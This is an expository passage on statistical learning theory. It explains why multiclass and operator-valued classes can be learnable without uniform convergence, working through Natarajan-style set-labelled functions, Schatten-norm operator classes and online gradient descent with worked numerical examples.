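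The logarithm cannot be removed by a better proof. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) distinguishes between a dimension that determines whether a class is learnable and one that also appears in both the upper and lower bounds on the sample size. With finitely many labels, both dimensions determine whether a class is learnable, but their ratio can be of order $\log k$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the inequality allows a factor of up to 73. A class may then be learnable from far fewer examples than uniform convergence needs, even though the two are equivalent under the theorem.

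In the online game, Hanneke and colleagues define the sequential graph dimension $d_{SG}$ as the Littlestone dimension of the zero-one loss class. They show that $d_{SG}$ is finite if and only if the adversarial law holds, and also if and only if the sequential Rademacher complexity goes to zero. The complexity is then of order $\sqrt{d_{SG}/T}$. They also prove that $d_{SG}\le 2d_L\log_2(ek)$, where $d_L$ is the Littlestone dimension of the original class and $k$ is the number of labels. For example, $d_{SG}$ is at most 114 when $d_L=5$ and $k=1000$.

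Their proof takes a tree of depth $n$ on which the members of the class can be right and wrong in every pattern, and compares the number of patterns with the number of scripts. A script is a choice of at most $d_L$ rounds and a label for each. It predicts the chosen labels in those rounds and copies the Standard Optimal Algorithm in the others. This algorithm makes at most $d_L$ mistakes when run on the labels of any member $h$, so the script that corrects those mistakes agrees with $h$ in every round. There are at most $(en/d_L)^{d_L}k^{d_L}$ scripts.

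At each node of the tree, the remaining scripts split into those that predict the reference label and those that do not. We follow the branch on which fewer scripts survive, so at least half of them drop out at every step, and after $n$ steps at most a fraction $2^{-n}$ is left. Some member has exactly the pattern of right and wrong along this path, and the script that agrees with it has survived. There were therefore at least $2^n$ scripts, and solving for $n$ gives the bound.

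The regret for $k$ labels is then at most of order $\sqrt{d_LT\log k}$, and no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{d_LT}$. Both this count and the batch one give bounds that grow with $k$. If $k$ is infinite, they give no bound, and for some classes no bound exists.

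## A multiclass problem that is easy to learn despite large Rademacher complexity

With infinitely many labels, a class can be about as easy to learn as any class even though both of its Rademacher complexities equal one half, the largest possible value. In the standard example, an online learner makes at most one mistake on realizable data, however many rounds are played.

### From binary numbers to named sets

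In 1988 Natarajan and Prasad Tadepalli published a theorem giving a single necessary and sufficient condition for learning functions with many values. *On Learning Sets and Functions* (Natarajan, 1989) replaced it because the proof was incorrect. In today's terms, the corrected theorem shows that a finite graph dimension is sufficient for batch learning and a finite Natarajan dimension is necessary, which leaves a gap between the two conditions. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989), a report first written in 1988, gives a learnable class in this gap, with a Natarajan dimension of 1 and an infinite graph dimension.

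The class has one function $f_a$ for each natural number $a$. The value $f_a(x)$ is $a$ if the $x$-th binary digit of $a$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so, counting digits from the right, $f_{13}$ is 13 at the points 1, 3 and 4 and 0 everywhere else. Natarajan remarked that the non-zero value of each function identifies it, so a learner that sees one non-zero value knows the whole function.

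Daniely and colleagues gave the class its present form in 2011, using sets instead of numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already separated learnability from uniform convergence in Vapnik's general setting. Daniely and colleagues were still surprised to find a separation in multiclass prediction, which closely resembles binary classification. In 2023 Hanneke and colleagues used the same class to separate online learnability from sequential uniform convergence.

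Let $\mathcal X$ be a countably infinite set of points. A label is either a subset of $\mathcal X$ or the symbol $*$. The class $\mathcal H$ has one function $h_A$ for every subset $A$. This function labels each point of $A$ with the whole set $A$, and it labels each point outside $A$ with $*$. One can think of $A$ as the membership list of a club. The label of a member is the complete list, and the label of anyone else is a star. On three points, four of the eight functions look like this:

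| Set $A$ | Label of 1 | Label of 2 | Label of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | $*$ | $*$ | $*$ |
| $\{2\}$ | $*$ | $\{2\}$ | $*$ |
| $\{1,3\}$ | $\{1,3\}$ | $*$ | $\{1,3\}$ |
| $\{1,2,3\}$ | $\{1,2,3\}$ | $\{1,2,3\}$ | $\{1,2,3\}$ |

No function in the class has the lowest loss on every example, because only $h_A$ is right on a point of $A$ labeled $A$. The learner has to use its data, so this is not the kind of trivial separation Vapnik wanted to exclude.

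### At most one mistake

The Littlestone dimension of $\mathcal H$ is 1. Suppose that each path of a complete binary tree of depth 2 is fitted by some member of the class. The two edges below the root carry different labels, so at least one of them carries a set $A$, and only $h_A$ produces that label. The node below that edge also has two edges with different labels, and $h_A$ can fit only one of them, so no such tree exists. A tree of depth 1 exists, because at any point $x$ the function $h_\varnothing$ gives the label $*$ and $h_{\{x\}}$ gives the label $\{x\}$. The Natarajan dimension is 1 by the same argument.

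In the realizable game, the learner can predict $*$ until some set $A$ appears as a correct label, and then predict as $h_A$ does. It makes at most one mistake, when $A$ first appears.

If the labels are noisy, one false label can mislead this rule for the rest of the game, so the learner has to hedge. It can run $T+1$ versions of the rule. Version 0 always predicts $*$. Version $t$ predicts $*$ up to and including round $t$ and then, if the correct label in that round was a set $A$, switches to $h_A$. Let $h_B$ be the best member of the class in hindsight. If $h_B$ is ever right with the label $B$, the version that switches at the first such round makes at most one mistake more than $h_B$. If $h_B$ is right only with the label $*$, version 0 does at least as well. Exponential weights over the $T+1$ versions then give

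$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \le\ 1+\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(T+1)},$$

or at most 216 after 10,000 rounds. This is the general agnostic learner of Hanneke and colleagues, applied to this class.

### The largest possible complexity

Uniform convergence fails on examples whose labels are all $*$. The loss of $h_A$ on $(x,*)$ is 1 if $x$ belongs to $A$ and 0 otherwise. For any $n$ distinct points and any pattern of right and wrong answers on them, $h_A$ produces that pattern when $A$ is the set of points where the pattern has a wrong answer. Since $n$ is arbitrary, the graph dimension is infinite. The sequential graph dimension is also infinite, because the same argument applies to a tree that has the $t$-th point at every node of level $t$.

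The Rademacher complexities follow in the same way. Given the random signs, let $A$ be the set of points with sign $+1$. The loss of $h_A$ is 1 exactly at those points, so the signed sum equals the number of plus signs, and its expectation is half the number of examples. The sequential complexity is therefore $1/2$ for every $T$. In the batch case the points come from a distribution and may repeat, but under the uniform distribution on $N$ points, repeats become arbitrarily rare as $N$ grows. The supremum of the Rademacher complexity over distributions is therefore also $1/2$ for every sample size.

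Thresholds on a line also have sequential Rademacher complexity $1/2$, but they are not learnable online, whereas the multiclass problem can be learned with at most one mistake. The regret bound $2T\,\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{seq}}_T$ equals $T$ for both classes, so it is vacuous.

The adversarial law of large numbers also fails, even if the adversary does not react to the sampler. Suppose the adversary presents a million distinct points, all labelled $*$, and the sampler keeps a thousand of them. Let $A$ be the set of discarded points. Then $h_A$ is right on the whole sample and wrong on 99.9 per cent of the stream, whatever method the sampler used.

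Sequential uniform convergence still implies online learnability, even with infinitely many labels, because, according to *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024), the Littlestone dimension of a class never exceeds its sequential graph dimension. To see why the inequality holds, take a shattered tree and use one of the two labels at each node as the reference label. Every path then corresponds to a pattern of right and wrong answers that some member of the class produces.

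### Two ERM rules and fifty examples

In a batch version, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely points, all with the true label $*$, and the learner sees 50 examples. Every $h_A$ whose set $A$ contains none of the sampled points has zero loss on the sample, so ERM may output any of them.

A bad ERM rule lets $A$ consist of all the unseen points. It fits the sample perfectly, but the sample contains at most 50 different points, so the rule is wrong on at least 950 of the 1,000 and its true error is at least 95 per cent. Because it errs on every unseen point, it needs about 3,000 examples to bring its expected error down to 5 per cent.

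The rule "predict $*$ until another label appears" is also an ERM rule. It outputs $h_\varnothing$ if every label in the sample is $*$, and $h_A$ if the label $A$ appears. Here it makes no errors at all. It also does well for every other target in the class. Suppose the target is $h_A$ and a random point falls in $A$ with probability $p$. The rule errs only if all 50 examples miss $A$, and in that case its error is $p$. Its expected error is therefore

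$$p(1-p)^{50}\ \le\ \tfrac1{51}\left(\tfrac{50}{51}\right)^{50}\approx 0.0073 .$$

The examples are likely to include a point from a large set, and missing a small set causes little error. The worst case is a set of about 20 of the 1,000 points. With $n$ examples, the expected error is below $1/(en)$ for any distribution and any number of points. Daniely and colleagues show that $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 60 examples are enough, compared with 74 in the bound for thresholds.

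The two rules differ only on samples in which every label is $*$. As soon as a set $A$ appears in a realizable sample, $h_A$ is the only member that fits, and every ERM rule must output it. With infinitely many points, though, this one difference in breaking ties determines whether the rule learns. For any sample size $n$, a uniform distribution on enough points makes the bad rule's error as close to 1 as we like. (Daniely and colleagues use only finite sets and sets with finite complements. This keeps the number of labels countable, and the bad rule can still choose everything outside the sample.)

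They also prove that every class with graph dimension $d_G$ of at least 2 has an ERM rule that needs order $d_G/\varepsilon$ examples. Their distribution puts probability $1-2\varepsilon$ on a single point and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so most examples repeat that point. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the same 1,000 points, the bad rule needs about 6,900 examples instead of 3,000. As in binary classification, uniform convergence therefore holds exactly when every ERM rule learns the class, but it no longer determines whether some ERM rule does.

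For noisy labels, the good rule considers only $h_\varnothing$ and the functions $h_A$ whose label $A$ appears in the sample. This is still ERM, because if $A$ does not appear, $h_A$ can be right only on examples with the label $*$, and $h_\varnothing$ is right on all of those. As in the binary case, the proof compares the sample with a second one. The whole class can produce $2^{2n}$ patterns of errors on two samples of size $n$, but the rule can output at most $2n+1$ different functions when trained on $n$ of those $2n$ examples. Since $\ln(2n+1)$ is much smaller than $n$, the excess error is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

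So the proof still bounds the gap between average loss and true error, but only for the few functions that the rule might output. Daniely and colleagues turn this into a rough principle that a good ERM rule considers only a small number of hypotheses for any given target.

### What a single label reveals

Replacing every set label with the word "member" shows why the random-label argument fails here. A learner then finds out whether a point is in $A$ but not what $A$ is. The class now contains every two-label function on $\mathcal X$, and no learner can learn it. Yet each function has the same loss as before on examples with the label $*$, and the Rademacher complexity is still $1/2$.

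Suppose again that there are 1,000 points, and that a fair coin toss decides whether each belongs to $A$. With the word "member" as the label, 50 examples give no information about the unseen points, so every learner has an expected error of about 48 per cent. With the real labels, the good rule fails only if all 50 examples fall outside $A$. If $A$ contains 500 of the points, this has probability $2^{-50}$, so the rule's expected error is about $4\times10^{-16}$.

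The coin-toss argument works only if each label is independent of the labels at other points. An adversary can choose $A$ by coin tosses, but the first time it shows a point of $A$, it must give the label $A$, which reveals the results of all the tosses. If it shows only points with the label $*$, a learner that predicts $*$ is always right. The adversary can therefore make the learner wrong only once, and doing so reveals the whole function. Specifying a subset of a 1,000-point set takes 1,000 bits, so one such label contains as much information as 1,000 yes-or-no labels.

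The loss class omits this information because, on an example labeled $*$, it records only whether $h_A$ is right, not which label $h_A$ gives when it is wrong.

*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) gives an even smaller example with this property. Its class is defined on only two points, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and contains a function with $h_t(x_0)=0$ and $h_t(x_1)=t$ for every natural number $t$. One example at $x_1$ identifies the function, so if a fixed realizable distribution gives $x_1$ probability $p$, the expected error of ERM is at most $p(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially. The paper proves that in binary classification, ERM is guaranteed an exponential rate only on finite classes. The loss class here is infinite, so applying the binary theory to it gives the wrong rate. The paper leaves open the rates of ERM for each fixed distribution when there are infinitely many labels.

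### The role of ERM and of the labels

*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* concludes from Natarajan's examples that uniform convergence and ERM do not suffice to explain multiclass learning. The class of functions $h_A$ fully supports the claim about uniform convergence. For ERM, it shows only that breaking ties arbitrarily is not enough, because one ERM rule learns the class very quickly. Stronger evidence against ERM comes from other classes that no proper learner can learn.

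Unlike the class in this example, some classes with a small Natarajan dimension cannot be learned. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) constructs one with Natarajan dimension 1, which disproves Natarajan's conjecture that every class with a finite Natarajan dimension is learnable. The paper also proves that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite.

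The separation needs infinitely many labels, or a number of labels that grows exponentially with the sample size. On $m$ points the functions $h_A$ use $2^m$ labels, and the graph dimension is $m$. With this many labels, the general inequality between the graph and Natarajan dimensions bounds the graph dimension by $4.67m$, so the gap is within a factor of 4.67 of the largest possible. But a vocabulary of 50,000 labels is only enough to give each subset of 15 points its own label. If all 15 points are equally likely and have the true label $*$, the bad ERM rule has an expected error of about 3 per cent after 50 examples. For the rule to keep failing as the sample size $n$ grows, the number of points must grow in proportion to $n$, and the number of labels is exponential in the number of points.

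Infinitely many labels are also not enough to separate batch learnability from uniform convergence. Daniely and colleagues call a class symmetric if any renaming of the labels of any member gives another member, which suits problems where the label names have no special meaning. They prove that in a symmetric class of Natarajan dimension $d_N$, each function uses at most $2d_N+1$ labels. If a function used more, its renamed versions would shatter a set of more than $d_N$ points. The graph dimension is then at most of order $d_N\ln d_N$, even if the label space is infinite, so batch learnability and uniform convergence coincide for symmetric classes. The class of functions $h_A$ is far from symmetric, since the learner relies on each label identifying one particular set.

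Labels that reveal only part of a function can still make learning much easier. In another example by Daniely and colleagues, each function is defined by a ball in $n$-dimensional space with centre $z$. The function gives points inside the ball the label $z$ and all other points the label $*$. The graph dimension is $n+1$ and the Natarajan dimension is 1. An ERM rule that outputs only labels from its sample needs a number of examples that does not depend on $n$, while the worst ERM rule needs order $n/\varepsilon$.

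One label reveals the centre of the ball but not its radius. The radius is easy to learn from random data, but in the online game the balls around a fixed centre behave like thresholds on the distance from it, so an adversary can use the binary search to force any learner to keep making mistakes. The functions $h_A$ are learnable online because a label that reveals $A$ determines the whole function.

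## Linear operators between infinite-dimensional spaces

A learner may have to predict a whole function instead of a label, such as the temperature at every point of a metal rod. *Operator Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the heat equation as its running example. The learner uses solved cases to find the map from the starting temperature profile to the profile some time later, so that the map can replace a slow numerical solver. Natarajan's construction, in which the answer identifies the map that produced it, also works here and again gives a class that is learnable without uniform convergence.

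### Singular values and Schatten norms

Such profiles are vectors in a Hilbert space, a vector space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. Given an orthonormal basis $e_1,e_2,\dots$ (perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the space), a vector $v$ can be written as a list of coordinates $v_1,v_2,\dots$, and $\|v\|^2$ is the sum of their squares. A linear operator maps vectors in one Hilbert space to vectors in another and preserves sums and scalar multiples. In round $t$ of the online game, the learner sees $x_t$, predicts a vector $\hat y_t$ and incurs the squared loss $\|\hat y_t-y_t\|^2$.

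A compact operator $f$ sends a set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions and scales the $n$-th direction by a factor $s_n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. These factors are its singular values. In suitable units, heat flow for time $t$ on a rod whose ends stay at temperature 0 multiplies the $n$-th sine wave of the starting temperature profile by $e^{-n^2t}$. At $t=0.1$ the first five singular values are therefore 0.90, 0.67, 0.41, 0.20 and 0.08.

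The Schatten $p$-norm collects the singular values into one number:

$$\|f\|_p=\Big(\sum_n s_n^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The Schatten $p$-norm is the trace norm for $p=1$ (about 2.3 for the rod) and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, the square root of the sum of all squared matrix entries, for $p=2$. As $p$ goes to infinity, it becomes the operator norm, which is the largest singular value, or the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch a vector. An operator with a hundred singular values equal to 1 has trace norm 100, Hilbert–Schmidt norm 10 and operator norm 1. The operator norm is never larger than the other two, so bounding it is the weakest of these conditions.

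### Every finite $p$ gives uniform convergence

*Learning Schatten–von Neumann Operators* (Tabaghi, de Hoop and Dokmanić, 2019) proves that, for random data and every finite $p$, ERM learns the class of operators with $\|f\|_p\le c$, with an excess loss of order $n^{-\min(1/2,\,1/p)}$. ERM searches an infinite-dimensional set, but it only has to find an $n\times n$ matrix, because projecting an operator onto the spans of the observed inputs and outputs raises neither its loss on the sample nor its norm.

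Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *Online Infinite-Dimensional Regression*, extended this to the online game. If inputs have length at most 1 and targets length at most $c$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \le\ 2T\,\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{seq}}_T\ \le\ 6c^2\,T^{\max(1/2,\;1-1/p)} .$$

The proof expands the square into $\|f(x)\|^2-2\langle f(x),y\rangle+\|y\|^2$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product. The last term does not involve $f$, so it averages to zero under the random signs. The middle term is linear in $f$, so its signed sum over the rounds is $-2\operatorname{tr}(fF)$, where $F=\sum_t\sigma_t\,x_t\otimes y_t$ is a random operator and $x_t\otimes y_t$ sends a vector $w$ to $\langle y_t,w\rangle x_t$. Hölder's inequality for Schatten norms bounds the trace by $\|f\|_p\|F\|_q$, with $1/p+1/q=1$.

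It remains to show that $\|F\|_q$ grows slowly. Each sign has mean zero given the earlier rounds, even when the examples depend on earlier signs, so the cross terms in $\|F\|_2^2$ vanish on average and $\|F\|_2$ has order $\sqrt T$. If $p\le2$, then $q\ge2$ and $\|F\|_q\le\|F\|_2$. If $p>2$, then $\|F\|_q\le T^{1/q-1/2}\|F\|_2$ because $F$ has at most $T$ non-zero singular values, so $\|F\|_q$ has order at most $T^{1/q}=T^{1-1/p}$. The same argument bounds the term $\|f(x)\|^2$, with $f$ followed by its adjoint in place of $f$.

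A learner that always predicts 0 has a regret of at most $c^2T$, which is 10,000 for $c=1$ and ten thousand rounds. The new bound is 600 when $p=2$ and 6,000 when $p=4$, but about 24,000 when $p=10$, which is worse than the trivial bound. The new bound also covers operators that average their input against a kernel, a function of two variables. If the kernel's square integrates to at most $c^2$, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is at most $c$ and the regret is at most $6c^2\sqrt T$. If either space has a finite dimension $d$, bounding the operator norm by $c$ is enough to bound the regret by $6c^2d\sqrt T$.

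### A bound on the operator norm is not enough

The bound degrades to order $T$ as $p$ goes to infinity, and Raman and colleagues show that no better proof would help. Their adversary presents a new basis vector $e_t$ in every round. The correct answer is $+c\,\psi_t$ or $-c\,\psi_t$, according to a fair coin toss, where $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots$ is an orthonormal basis of the output space. Whatever the learner predicts, its expected loss is at least $c^2$, because

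$$\tfrac12\|\hat y-c\psi_t\|^2+\tfrac12\|\hat y+c\psi_t\|^2=\|\hat y\|^2+c^2 .$$

The operator that sends each $e_t$ to its correct answer stretches every direction by $c$, so its operator norm is $c$ and its total loss is zero. The regret is at least $c^2T$, and no learner does better than always predicting 0. For finite $p$ the same operator's norm is too large, but multiplying the operator by $T^{-1/p}$ brings it into the class and gives a lower bound of $c^2T^{1-1/p}$. This matches the upper bound to within a factor of 6 for $p\ge2$. For $p<2$ the optimal regret is open, and Raman and colleagues conjecture that regret can grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

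Random data do not help either, for the same reason as in binary classes of infinite VC dimension. For any sample size, if the inputs are drawn uniformly from enough basis vectors, the excess loss is as close to $c^2$ as we like.

Two papers from 2026 obtain positive results for bounded operators by measuring the error differently. *Optimal Multiscale Learning of Linear Operators* (2026) considers operators between Sobolev spaces, whose norms include derivatives, and finds that the optimal error falls as a power of the sample size when the error is measured in another Sobolev operator norm. *Sequential operator learning under dependent data* (Oliveira, 2026) lets the inputs depend on earlier observations and bounds the error against trace-class test operators, for example the error at one input along one output direction. The adversary above places each round's entire loss in a new output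 direction, and the squared length of the error counts all those directions equally.

### Operators that read binary digits

For the full class $\|f\|_p\le c$, learnability and uniform convergence thus hold together when $p$ is finite and fail together when only the operator norm is bounded. To separate them, Raman and colleagues turned Natarajan's 1989 class of functions into operators. Let $b_k[n]$ be the $n$-th binary digit of $k$, counting from the right. Define

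$$f_k(v)=\Big(\sum_n b_k[n]\,v_n\Big)e_k ,$$

and add the operator $f_0$ that sends everything to 0. The operator $f_k$ adds up the coordinates of the input at the positions where $k$ has the digit 1 and writes the sum along the direction $e_k$. Since 13 is 1101 in binary, $f_{13}(v)=(v_1+v_3+v_4)\,e_{13}$. The inputs are vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most 1, so every output has length at most 1. The targets are all vectors of length at most 1.

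The sequential Rademacher complexity is large even on the examples $(e_1,0),(e_2,0),\dots,(e_T,0)$, which do not depend on the signs. The loss of $f_k$ on $(e_t,0)$ is $b_k[t]^2 = b_k[t]$, since the digit is 0 or 1. As with the functions $h_A$, for any signs some member of the class has loss 1 exactly where the sign is $+1$. For the signs $+,-,+,+$ it is $f_{13}$. The complexity is at least $1/2$ for every $T$, or $T/2$ in the undivided form that Raman and colleagues use.

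This does not contradict the theorem for finite $p$, because the norms of the $f_k$ have no common bound. Each $f_k$ has rank one, so it has a single non-zero singular value, and all its Schatten norms equal that value. It is the square root of the number of ones in the binary expansion of $k$, which is $\sqrt3$ for $k=13$ and 10 for a number with a hundred ones. Raman and colleagues omit the square root and give the trace norm as the number of ones, which is at most $\log_2k+1$. The correct value also satisfies that bound, so their conclusion that every $f_k$ is a trace-class operator still holds.

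### Learning from the large coordinates of past targets

If some $f_k$ fits all the data, the learner can predict 0 until a non-zero target appears. That target is a multiple of $e_k$, so it identifies $k$, much as a set label identified $h_A$ in the multiclass example. The total loss is at most 1.

Without that assumption, a target can be any vector of length at most 1, possibly with every coordinate nonzero. It no longer identifies a single operator, but it still yields a short list of candidates. A coordinate of $y_t$ is large if its absolute value is at least $1/(2\sqrt T)$. The squares of the coordinates sum to at most 1 and each large coordinate contributes at least $1/(4T)$, so a target has at most $4T$ large coordinates.

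As in the noisy multiclass game, the learner combines simple rules, called experts, with exponential weights. For each round $i$ and each large coordinate $k$ of $y_i$, one expert predicts 0 through round $i$ and $f_k(x_t)$ in each later round $t$. The experts with $i=T$ predict 0 in every round. There are at most $4T^2$ experts and the losses are between 0 and 4, so the learner's regret against the best expert is at most $8\sqrt{T\ln(2T)}$.

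Some expert must then do nearly as well as the best operator, $f_k$ say. The expert to look at is the one that switches to $f_k$ in the first round where coordinate $k$ of the target is large. Before that round it predicts 0 where it should have predicted $f_k(x_t)$. Write $f_k(x_t)=u\,e_k$, and let $w$ be the $k$-th coordinate of $y_t$. The extra loss in such a round is

$$\|y_t\|^2-\|f_k(x_t)-y_t\|^2=2uw-u^2=w^2-(u-w)^2\le w^2<\frac1{4T}.$$

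So if the target has little in the direction $e_k$, predicting $f_k(x_t)$ could not have gained much over predicting 0. Over all the rounds before the switch the extra loss is below $1/4$. In the round of the switch it is at most $w^2\le1$, and afterwards it is zero. If coordinate $k$ is never large, the expert that always predicts 0 is within $1/4$ of $f_k$. Raman and colleagues argue by two cases instead of completing the square, which gives 2 in place of $5/4$, and their final bound is

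$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le 2+8\sqrt{T\ln(2T)} .$$

For ten thousand rounds this is about 2,520, compared with 10,000 for always predicting 0. The algorithm is hardly practical because it may have to track 400 million experts, but the regret depends only on the logarithm of that number.

### The same class on random data

Because the examples $(e_t,0)$ do not depend on the signs, the ordinary Rademacher complexity is large too, and uniform convergence fails for random samples. As in the multiclass example, a bad ERM rule exists. When every target in the sample is 0, it outputs the $f_k$ whose ones are at all the unseen positions. If the inputs are 1,000 basis vectors, this index $k$ has about 300 decimal digits.

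Online-to-batch conversion nevertheless gives a batch learner. The squared loss is convex, so the learner can average its successive predictors. After 10,000 examples, its expected excess loss is at most 0.26. The average of several $f_k$ is usually not an $f_k$, so this learner is improper.

This failure of uniform convergence at every sample size requires an infinite-dimensional output space. If the outputs have $D$ coordinates, only $D+1$ of the operators remain, and the Hoeffding bound for finite classes gives uniform convergence at a fixed accuracy with order $\ln D$ examples.

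### Targets that no finite set approximates

Having infinitely many possible answers is not enough to separate learnability from uniform convergence, since real-valued classes with absolute loss have a continuum of answers and still obey the equivalence theorems. Raman and colleagues point out that their class and the multiclass one both have a target space that is not totally bounded under the distance that the loss defines. A space is totally bounded if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, finitely many points come within $\varepsilon$ of every point in it. For the interval $[-1,1]$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten points are enough. Under the zero-one loss, any two different labels are at distance 1, so infinitely many labels need infinitely many points when $\varepsilon$ is small. The unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also needs infinitely many points for small $\varepsilon$, because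 it contains infinitely many basis vectors, any two of which are $\sqrt2$ apart.

The connection is plausible, because approximating the answers by a finite set makes the problem close to one with finitely many labels, where the bounds depend only on the logarithm of the number of labels. But Raman and colleagues observe only that two constructions share this feature, and do not state the connection as a theorem. The feature is not sufficient for a separation between learnability and uniform convergence, because the Schatten classes with finite $p$ have the same kind of target space and uniform convergence holds for them.

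The number of predictors needed to approximate a class, its covering number, is also a poor guide to learnability here. *Operator Learning* gives the example of the constant operators, each of which outputs the same vector $w$ of length at most 1 for every input. No finite set of them approximates all the others, so bounds based on covering numbers are vacuous. Yet learning the class only requires estimating a mean, and the average of the observed outputs has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Uniform convergence also holds for this class under the squared loss. After expanding the square, the gap between the empirical and expected loss of $w$ depends on $w$ only through its inner product with the error of the sample mean, which is small for all $w$ at once. This class is therefore too large for covering-number bounds but still satisfies uniform convergence, which the $f_k$ do not.

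The survey poses the problem of finding a dimension that is finite exactly when a class of operators is learnable, and suggests generalising the fat-shattering dimension. The simplest candidate, the fat-shattering dimension of the loss class, fails because it is infinite for the $f_k$, which are learnable. The survey also covers nonlinear operators that are assumed only to be Lipschitz, meaning that they magnify distances by at most a fixed factor. For these, it reports that the best possible error falls like $1/\log n$, so halving the error requires squaring the number of examples $n$.

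### Bounded operators that learn without uniform convergence

The norms of the $f_k$ grow without limit, so their outputs stay small only because the inputs are restricted. Raman and colleagues therefore asked whether learnability and sequential uniform convergence coincide for every class of compact operators whose operator norms stay below a fixed bound. They do not always coincide, and a small change to the paper's construction gives a counterexample, which the paper does not include.

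The norm of $f_{13}$ exceeds 1 because the operator adds three coordinates along a single direction. Give every pair $(n,k)$ its own basis vector $\psi_{n,k}$ of the output space instead, and let

$$g_k(v)=\sum_n b_k[n]\,v_n\,\psi_{n,k}.$$

This operator copies the selected coordinates of $v$ into separate directions and drops the rest, so it never lengthens a vector and its operator norm is 1 for every $k\ge1$. The inputs can now be any vectors of length at most 1. The loss of $g_k$ on $(e_t,0)$ is still $b_k[t]$, so the sequential Rademacher complexity is again at least $1/2$.

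The learner carries over because different $g_k$ write into perpendicular subspaces. Let $q$ be the projection of the target $y_t$ onto the subspace of $g_k$. The squared lengths of these projections add up to at most 1 over all $k$, so at most $4T$ of them have length $1/(2\sqrt T)$ or more, and these make the list. If $k$ is not on it, predicting 0 costs little, since

$$\|y_t\|^2-\|g_k(x_t)-y_t\|^2=\|q\|^2-\|g_k(x_t)-q\|^2\le\|q\|^2<\frac1{4T}.$$

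The rest of the argument and the regret bound are unchanged, so a common bound on the operator norm does not restore the equivalence. Which classes of bounded operators are learnable remains open.

### Why the squared loss matters

The proof for finite $p$ relies on expanding the square, and with other convex losses uniform convergence can fail even when the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is bounded. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) considers matrices $W$ within Hilbert–Schmidt distance 1 of a fixed matrix $W_0$. The loss is convex in the output $Wx$ and changes by at most the distance the output moves. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts $W$ after each example, has an expected excess loss of at most $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ examples, whatever the size of the matrices, so 400 examples are enough to bring it down to 0.05.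 Uniform convergence still fails for some choices of $W_0$ and the loss, even when $W_0$ has a small operator norm.

The construction resembles the binary-digit operators. Each input $x_i$ combines a basis vector for the index $i$ with one extra vector common to all inputs. The matrix $W_0$ copies the index into the output, and $W$ differs from $W_0$ only in sending the extra vector to a direction that represents a set $A$. The output therefore encodes both $i$ and $A$. A convex loss, defined as a maximum of linear functions, can then be larger when $i$ is in $A$ than when it is not, so the class produces every pattern of high and low losses. With the squared loss, $W_0$ does not cause this problem, because subtracting $W_0x$ from the target moves the centre of the class back to zero.

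Magen and Shamir need a number of outputs exponential in the number of points. Schliserman and Koren (2024), in *Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction*, use nearly perpendicular vectors, because $k$ dimensions can hold exponentially many of them. They prove that with $k$ outputs some ERM rule needs order $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithms, to reach an excess loss of $\varepsilon$, and a known upper bound matches this. Gradient descent needs order $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a thousand outputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the ERM rule needs 100,000 examples and gradient descent needs 100. Stochastic convex optimisation means minimising an expected convex function from random samples. Schliserman and Koren also show how to rewrite any such problem with $d$ parameters as a prediction problem of this kind with order $d$ outputs.

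## Stochastic convex optimisation

Schliserman and Koren's vector-valued predictors are a special case of stochastic convex optimisation, a simpler problem in which a candidate need not predict anything. A candidate is a point $w$ in the unit ball of $d$-dimensional space, so its length is at most 1. Each data point $z$ determines a loss $\ell(w,z)$ that is convex in $w$, meaning the loss halfway between two candidates is at most the average of their losses. The loss is also 1-Lipschitz, so moving $w$ changes it by at most the distance moved. The goal is again a small expected loss $L_D(w)$. One example is finding the point with the least average distance to a random point $z$, where $\ell(w,z)=\|w-z\|$.

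### Gradient descent in any dimension

In the online version, the learner plays $w_t$ and the adversary then names $z_t$. Martin Zinkevich's online gradient descent, from 2003, starts at the origin. After each round it takes a small step against the gradient $g_t$ of the loss and, if the step leaves the ball, returns to the nearest point $\Pi$ of the ball:

$$w_{t+1}=\Pi(w_t-\eta g_t).$$

The analysis tracks the squared distance from $w_t$ to a fixed competitor $u$. Returning to the ball never increases this distance, and $g_t$ has length at most 1, so

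$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|w_t-u\|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle+\eta^2 .$$

By convexity, $\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle$ is at least $\ell(w_t,z_t)-\ell(u,z_t)$. Whenever the learner loses more than $u$, it therefore moves closer to $u$, apart from the small error $\eta^2$. The first distance is at most 1, and adding up the rounds gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac1{2\eta}+\frac{\eta T}2=\sqrt T\quad\text{for }\eta=1/\sqrt T .$$

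After 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 100. The dimension appears nowhere in the argument, which also works in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

Online-to-batch conversion turns this into a batch learner that goes through the sample once and outputs the average of the $w_t$. This learner is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its expected excess loss is at most $1/\sqrt n$. No learner can improve on that order, even in one dimension, because solving the problem can require finding which way a coin is biased, and detecting a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$ takes about $n$ tosses.

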